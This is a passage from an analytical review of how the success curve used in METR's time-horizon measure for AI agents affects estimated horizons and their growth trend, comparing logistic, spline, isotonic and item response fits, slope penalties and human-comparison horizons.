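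Splitting individual runs between folds would favour the staircase even more. An agent's repeated runs on a task usually all pass or all fail, so the training data would nearly always reveal the result of a held-out run. We don't know how Gulyas made his folds, so we can't treat his scores as evidence that isotonic curves predict new kinds of task better. His logistic fits also use METR's separate slopes, which Barry had found to predict worse than a shared slope.

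To deal with the staircase's sudden jumps, Gulyas refits it to many random resamples of the data and reads the horizons off the median curve. Ordinary resampling doesn't give valid intervals for isotonic regression, so he draws smaller samples of size n^(2/3). For a suite of 228 tasks, that would be about 37 tasks per resample.

### One bend shared by all agents

Nguyen and Fithian take the shared-slope logistic as their baseline and relax a different assumption. Their first statistical model replaces the straight line in log human time with a monotone spline:

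logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each of the 26 agents has its own ability, α, but they all share the slope β and the function f. f is a spline with four interior knots. Its values at the shortest and longest task lengths are fixed, because otherwise stretching f and shrinking β would give the same predictions. If f is a straight line, the model is the shared-slope logistic.

We can think of f as converting human time into difficulty for AI agents. Where f is steep, a small increase in human time makes a task much harder for an agent. Where it is flat, longer tasks are on average no harder.

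Their second model is an item response model. It gives every task its own difficulty, which is the sum of three parts:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the family effect, so sixteen similar puzzles do not count as sixteen independent results, even without special weights. Both effects are normally distributed with mean zero, and their spread can change with task length. An agent's chance of success on a given task is logistic in α − βθ. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average this chance over the difficulties that a new task from a new family could have, so the resulting horizons are marginal.

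This second model also allows repeated runs on a task to agree more often than the agent's ability and the task's difficulty would predict. A correlation ρ, estimated from the data, measures the extra agreement, so n runs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, eight runs would count as about 1.8. Barry had tried the same method with ρ fixed at 0.1, so that eight runs counted as nearly five.

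Nguyen and Fithian also tried fitting in two stages. They first estimated task difficulties from the agents' results without using human time, then fitted a spline to those difficulties. This approach predicted nearly as well as the other two models, so the gain from replacing the straight line with a curve doesn't seem to depend much on how they estimated the curve.

### Twelve held-out scores

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. In Barry's test, other agents' results on a held-out family could stay in the fitting data. That hardly matters when agents share only a slope, but a shared spline fitted to those results could already reflect how hard the family was. Leaving each family out for every agent at once avoids this.

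Nguyen and Fithian used four measures of prediction error. Two are the usual log-loss and Brier score, and the other two score the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failed run on a task shorter than the horizon, 0.2 for a successful run on a longer task, and zero otherwise. If an agent's true success rate at some task length is p, the expected penalty per run is 0.8(1 − p) if that length is below the horizon and 0.2p if it is above. These are equal when p is 80%, so the agent's true 80% horizon has the lowest expected penalty. They average over success levels within 5 percentage points of 50% or 80%, because the score at any single level is noisy.

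They calculated each measure with three sets of weights, giving twelve scores in all: every task equal, every family equal, and METR's compromise between the two. The shared-slope logistic beat METR's separate slopes on eleven of the twelve, which supports Barry's result. Both new models beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve.

These are comparisons of point estimates. Nguyen and Fithian give each difference an 80% and a 95% interval, treating the 79 families as the independent units. For most individual agents the intervals include zero, so the case for freer curves depends on pooling the agents. The twelve scores are also closely related, because they use the same runs and the Brier score is exactly twice the average of the horizon scores over all success levels. Doing better on all twelve is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent tests.

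When Nguyen and Fithian calculated the horizon score at every success level, giving families equal weight, the new models did better at almost every level above 40%. Their advantage was less consistent below 40%, so the evidence for the spline is stronger for 50% and 80% horizons than for 20% horizons.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is, on average, only slightly harder for an agent than a 3-minute task.

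This changes what an increase in the horizon means. On METR's plot, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. An invented example shows how different they could be. Suppose the odds of success fall by a factor of only 1.5 between 3 and 30 minutes, but by a factor of 6.9 (a slope of 0.84) between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

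| Agent's 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 87% | 50% |

The first tenfold increase raises success by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the second raises it by 31 to 37. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern in METR's data. At every task length they plot, the agents with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons differ less in success rate than other pairs of agents whose horizons are similarly far apart.

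Horizons in the flat stretch are also unstable because, on any shallow curve, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. In the invented example, an agent that improved from 49% to 51% on these tasks would lengthen its horizon by 58%, compared with 10% if the slope were 0.84 throughout.

Gulyas's isotonic fits also show signs of a flat stretch, although he doesn't look for one. None of his 18 agents has a 50% horizon between 15 and 45 minutes. The horizon jumps from 14.5 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46.5 minutes for o1-preview, a factor of 3.2. Gulyas also reports a measure based on the area under the whole success curve, which is less sensitive to what happens near 50%. It rises from 12.1 to 18.9 minutes between the same two models, a factor of 1.6. Because he used METR's data too, his results show that the pattern survives a different method, but not whether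 it would appear on new tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian separate two problems that a flat stretch creates. The first is poor predictiveness, meaning that human time does not predict an agent's success well. To judge this, they draw a reference line with the slope at which human time would explain half of the variance in difficulty. By this standard, the relationship is strong over the whole suite but weak between 2 and 30 minutes. The second is poor comparability, meaning that equal steps in log human time are not equal steps in difficulty. A suite could have good predictiveness everywhere and still lack comparability if difficulty rose twice as fast in one part of the range as in another.

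The flat stretch may come from how METR assembled the suite. HCAST tasks, unlike the shorter SWAA questions, require the agent to run commands and handle files. If that requirement adds a similar amount of difficulty to every short HCAST task, difficulty would jump where HCAST begins, at about a minute, and then level off until the length of the work mattered more than the set-up. This is only a conjecture, and the tasks in the stretch could also differ in subject or have unreliable human times. Because f can't fall, the spline would also turn a mild reversal into a flat stretch.

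### Why sharing the spline helps

Barry's monotone spline did not beat the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate spline to each agent.

A spline fitted to one agent gets its whole shape from that agent's results on 228 tasks, most of which the agent either always passes or always fails. With 15 knots for each of 20 agents, Barry's splines had roughly 300 coefficients in total. A shared spline needs only a handful besides the agents' abilities and the common slope. If a few 10-minute tasks happen to suit one agent, its own spline will bend to fit them, but a shared spline will barely change unless the same tasks also suit the other agents.

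Pooling agents can't average away peculiarities of the tasks, since every agent attempts the same suite. If METR chose unusually easy 20-minute tasks, all 26 agents would find them easy, and the shared spline would bend to fit. In the family-level test, the bend improved predictions on task families left out of the fit, so it can't be due to one or two odd families. It could still be due to how METR generally builds tasks of that length.

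The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, however. Barry's splines also had many more knots, and he chose them to minimise squared error instead of log-loss. A separate spline with only one or two extra parameters per agent might have done better.

Most of the improvement comes from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Nguyen and Fithian grouped six such agents' results by task length and found that success rates level off for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, while the logistic curve keeps falling. Switching to a freer curve moves some of these agents' 50% horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

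A short calculation shows why the strongest agents' curves hardly change. It compares a logistic curve with a slope of 0.84 to a curve that is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, at the logistic curve's value in the middle of that range.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Logistic at 2 minutes | Logistic at 30 minutes | Flat curve at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 76% | 25% | about 50% |
| 12 hours | 99.3% | 93.5% | 97.8% |

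For the 8-minute agent, the curves differ by about 25 percentage points at each end of the stretch. For the 12-hour agent, they differ by at most 4 points, because its success rate is close to 100% and has little room to vary. The weakest agents fail most tasks of 2 minutes or more, so their curves differ mainly in the tail, where success is rare.

So most of the evidence for the flat stretch comes from agents in the middle. The shared spline assumes that the stretch applies equally to the best recent agents, but their results can't confirm or rule this out with much confidence. The assumption makes little difference to their horizons, which are well beyond 30 minutes.

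### Abilities expressed in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities α from their item response model, stretched and shifted them onto METR's scale, and compared them with METR's published horizons. The match was nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.996 on the log scale. The horizons from the model's spline are visibly further from METR's, especially between 2 and 30 minutes.

The spline model turns an ability into a horizon by finding the human time at which f equals α/β. In the logistic model, f is a straight line, so α/β is already the log horizon. METR's horizons therefore match the spline model's abilities before it uses the curved f to convert difficulty back into human time.

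Nguyen and Fithian explain that an agent's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat stretch affects only some tasks. A straight line is close enough to f over the whole suite to give nearly the right abilities. But converting an ability into minutes depends on f at a single point, where the straight line can be far off.

The match is less surprising because, whether agents share a slope or a spline, an agent's ability depends only on its weighted total of passes. If all agents attempted the same tasks, the straight-line and spline fits therefore rank them in the same order and differ only in the spacing between them. The item response model and METR's separate slopes both depart from this rule, but apparently not by much.

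A high R² is also easy to reach when horizons range from minutes to many hours. If log horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical discrepancy of about 14%. This is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

For agents in the flat stretch, then, METR's number is better understood as an ability score expressed in minutes than as the length of task the agent completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f really is bent, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may be a good measure of ability. They suggest plotting abilities directly when it is unclear what human time measures. That would lose the main attraction of METR's chart, which is that most people can picture a one-hour task but not an ability of 1.3.

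The two interpretations mostly agree outside the flat stretch, including from 30 minutes up to TH1.1's longest tasks, at 30 hours, because f is nearly straight there. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight for longer tasks, and a new flat stretch could begin after a day or so. A small improvement in ability could then add days to the horizon of an agent that reached it, and a straight-line fit would make this look like a leap in progress.

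## How far do these choices move published horizons and their trend?

A different success curve can shorten a strong agent's 50% horizon by about a third and double its 80% horizon. The growth rate is much less sensitive to the choice of curve, because an error of that size equals only a few months of progress at the recent pace.

### The effect on a single agent

Barry's March note for METR compares the standard logistic fit with eleven alternatives. For recent agents, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

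Most of the alternatives give these agents steeper curves than METR's, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon rises. Fitting all agents with one shared slope lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 96 minutes. Gulyas's isotonic fit has a similar effect for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of about 3.7 hours, compared with METR's 5.3 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, compared with METR's 42 minutes.

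Barry's estimates allow a comparison with other changes to the analysis. They apply mainly to the strongest recent agents.

| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Correct for noise in human times | about 30% lower | about 20% higher |
| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | lower for most recent agents |
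| Remove the penalty on steep slopes | up to 20% lower | higher |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller change |
| Drop the family weights or the SWAA tasks | less than 10% either way | less than 10% either way |

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, so most of these changes fall within them. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new agent is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

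However, the intervals leave out uncertainty about the curve. If we treated a factor of 1.5 as an independent error on top of a factor of 2, the combined interval would be only slightly wider, extending by a factor of about 2.2. But that interval doesn't reflect the fact that most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon. METR's figures for the strongest agents are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least as far as the curve is concerned.

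### Why the strongest agents move most

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the test suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than an hour, and the agent's results on them determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The suite has few tasks longer than 12 hours, so the crossing point for an agent with a 12-hour horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls beyond the shorter tasks, where the agent still usually succeeds.

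Suppose the results reliably show that an agent passes a share q of tasks of length m. On a logistic curve through that point,

h = m (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

If q is 50%, the horizon h equals m whatever the slope. If q is 80%, h is 10 times m with a slope of 0.6 but only 5.2 times m with a slope of 0.84, so the choice of slope can nearly halve one agent's horizon without changing another's.

### The penalty on steep slopes

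METR's own correction in March 2026 shows this effect. Until then, its software did not maximise the log-likelihood alone. For each agent, it maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from producing extreme values when data are scarce. But this one pulled each slope towards zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success, and there was no good reason to favour that value. The pull was strongest where the data said least about the slope.

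When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated the agent's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.53. The correction changed these to 12 hours and about 70 minutes, a slope of 0.60. The two curves cross between two and three hours, at a success rate of about 71%. The original, penalised curve is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so its 80% horizon is shorter and its 50% horizon is longer.

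For a weak agent, the tasks that determine the curve are mostly longer than its horizon. If its results set the curve at 29% success for some task length, the same flattening would shorten its 50% horizon by about 17%. The penalty therefore understated the horizons of weak agents and overstated those of strong ones, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. It affected agents in between less. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it changed 80% horizons most for earlier agents.

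Barry notes that the penalty is technically still in the code, with C raised to 100,000 so that it makes no practical difference.

METR kept the logistic curve after the correction. In early September 2026, its time horizon page still described one logistic fit per agent, and its update log listed no method change after 3 March. Barry's note plots the alternatives for 20 agents, but METR presents them as a sensitivity check, not official horizons. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

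### Does the logistic curve create the exponential trend?

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42) argues that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. METR tends to add agents that it expects to advance the frontier, and with a logistic curve, an agent that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The evidence is that overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7 are enough to recover the trend.

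A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee had quickly fitted a straight line to success rates against log human time. Some fits were very bad and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter had estimated success at each length by local regression and found a similar trend.

The METR employee attributed the trend to two facts. The tasks are spread roughly evenly in log human time, and agents' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Some algebra shows why these are enough. Suppose task lengths run evenly on a log scale from a shortest length a to a longest length b, and an agent passes every task up to its horizon h and fails every longer one. Its overall accuracy is then

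A = ln(h/a) / ln(b/a)

and therefore

h = a (b/a)^A

The horizon is exponential in accuracy even though the success curve here is a sudden drop, not a logistic. A symmetric S-curve gives the same result if it levels off within the suite's range of task lengths, because failures on tasks shorter than the horizon balance passes on longer ones. An asymmetric curve with a fixed slope multiplies every horizon by the same constant, so the growth rate stays the same.

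METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should correspond to about 6 percentage points of accuracy. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 1.8 times GPT-5's and 2.8 times o3's. The commenter, going by METR's logistic fits, put it at about two times GPT-5's and three times o3's.

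The formula also contradicts the claim that the trend is guaranteed. If successive yearly gains in accuracy were 10, 5 and 2.5 points, horizons would grow by factors of 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3, and the trend would visibly bend. One more solved task lengthens the horizon by about 10% in the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the original suite had 14 tasks. But as another commenter pointed out, whether that gain continues the trend depends on how long it takes. A 10% gain in two weeks would fit a four-month doubling time, whereas the same gain in a year would be close to stagnation.

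After seeing the replies, shash42 moved towards the view that the logistic fit doesn't matter, and guessed that the trend would have broken if agents had made no progress for months. The demonstration does show the narrower point that, on a suite like METR's, the trend in horizons contains little information beyond the trend in overall accuracy.

Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth entirely empirical because the fits never use release dates. The software therefore can't impose a trend over time, but minutes of human time may still be the wrong scale. One commenter on shash42's post argued that a year of heavy investment raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and that this looks like a threefold advance only when converted to human time. The commenter doubted that Claude Opus 4.5 was twice as good at software engineering as its recent predecessors.

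A METR researcher answered that task time naturally grows exponentially with complexity, because a task one level more complex usually breaks down into several tasks of the level below. The researcher also didn't expect an agent with twice the horizon to feel twice as good, and guessed that it might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only 1.2. So the two sides agree more than they seem to in the thread. Horizons can grow exponentially while practical usefulness grows much more slowly, and no choice of success curve would change that.

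### How much the growth rate moves

Curve choice mainly affects the horizons of the strongest agents, so it changes the slope at the recent end of the trend instead of shifting the whole trend. From GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a horizon of 4 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, horizons doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If a different curve lowered only the last horizon by 35%, the doubling time between those two agents would be 5.1 months. Gulyas's switch to isotonic fits had an effect of similar size, lengthening the doubling time from 121 to 130 days. Moss's item response model gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), which he considers similar to METR's estimate.

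Trends over shorter periods are more sensitive to the choice of curve. At 4.3 months per doubling, horizons double 2.8 times in a year. Lowering only the last horizon by 35% would reduce this to 2.2 doublings and lengthen the doubling time to 5.5 months. Although the trend since 2023 doesn't need checking under several curves, a claim that progress sped up or slowed down over the past year therefore does.

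The human times also have a large effect on individual horizons and a small one on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times, using code written mostly by AI. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

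ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might matter more. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the listed times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. Suppose tasks listed at 10 hours would take a typical professional 20, tasks listed at 10 minutes are correct, and the error grows steadily in between. An agent whose published horizon rose from 10 minutes to 10 hours would then have gained 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and the true doubling time would be 14% shorter than the published one.

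Forecasts depend more on the shape of the trend over time than on the success curve. METR found that an exponential fitted horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for agents released up to March 2025. Moss later fitted four trend shapes to the TH1.1 data and found that all four matched past horizons about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on METR's updated suite.

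### Horizons measured against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes defining an agent's horizon as the task length where its success curve crosses the human one, rather than where it falls to 50%. METR's contractors also fail more often on longer tasks, and a logistic curve fitted to their attempts has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. Requiring an agent to pass half of all month-long tasks may therefore demand more than people achieve. The proposed definition raises GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to about 4.5 hours, because the model was more reliable than the contractors on tasks up to that length.

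If people have a 50% horizon H and a slope B, setting the two logistic curves equal gives the crossing point

t\* = H (h/H)^(β/(β − B))

The difference between the slopes is in the denominator of the exponent, so the crossing point becomes enormous when the slopes are nearly equal. The post gives slopes of 0.38 for people and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, or 0.55 and 0.58 after converting from base-2 to natural logarithms. This gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a slope of 0.84, has a horizon of 440 minutes.

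The author warns against taking the 444 billion literally, because the estimate is extremely sensitive to small errors and both fitted curves are close to zero at that length, giving people and the agent each about a 1 in 200,000 chance of success.

The next table shows how sensitive the measure is to the agent's slope. It holds fixed the human curve and Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon (289 minutes in the data the post used).

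| Agent's slope (β) | 80% horizon | Length at which the agent's curve crosses the human curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 55 minutes | 37 hours |
| 0.70 | 40 minutes | 240 hours |
| 0.65 | 34 minutes | 1,600 hours |
| 0.60 | 29 minutes | 51 years |
| 0.577 | 26 minutes | roughly 500,000 years |

The crossing point moves to longer tasks as the agent gets less reliable on short ones. One commenter suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long horizon because it did surprisingly poorly on tasks much shorter than that horizon, and the table shows how that could happen. The post also used METR's figures from before the March correction. If removing the penalty raised this agent's slope by about 0.07, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change the human curve, the crossing point would fall to roughly 2,000 hours.

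The post reports that horizons measured this way double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period. Much of that difference comes from the formula. If every agent had a slope of 0.84, the exponent would be about 2.9, and a doubling time of 6.8 months would become 2.4 months without any change in the agents.

The author also argues that these horizons are on course to become infinite at a finite date, because agents' slopes are approaching the human one. A hyperbola fitted much better than an exponential, but the author cautions that this depends heavily on which agents are included. The trend in slopes is also noisy, and Barry found that a single slope for all agents predicts held-out results better than separate slopes. If that single slope were steeper than the human one, the crossing point would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

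The human curve is just as uncertain. METR has said that its contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. By the post's calculation, if better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of those tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

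Comparisons of success rates at a fixed task length are much more stable. On 8-hour tasks, the curve fitted to METR's human contractors gives a success rate of about 30%. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 43% with a slope of 0.58 and 40% with a slope of 0.84, so the agent does better than the contractors under either slope.
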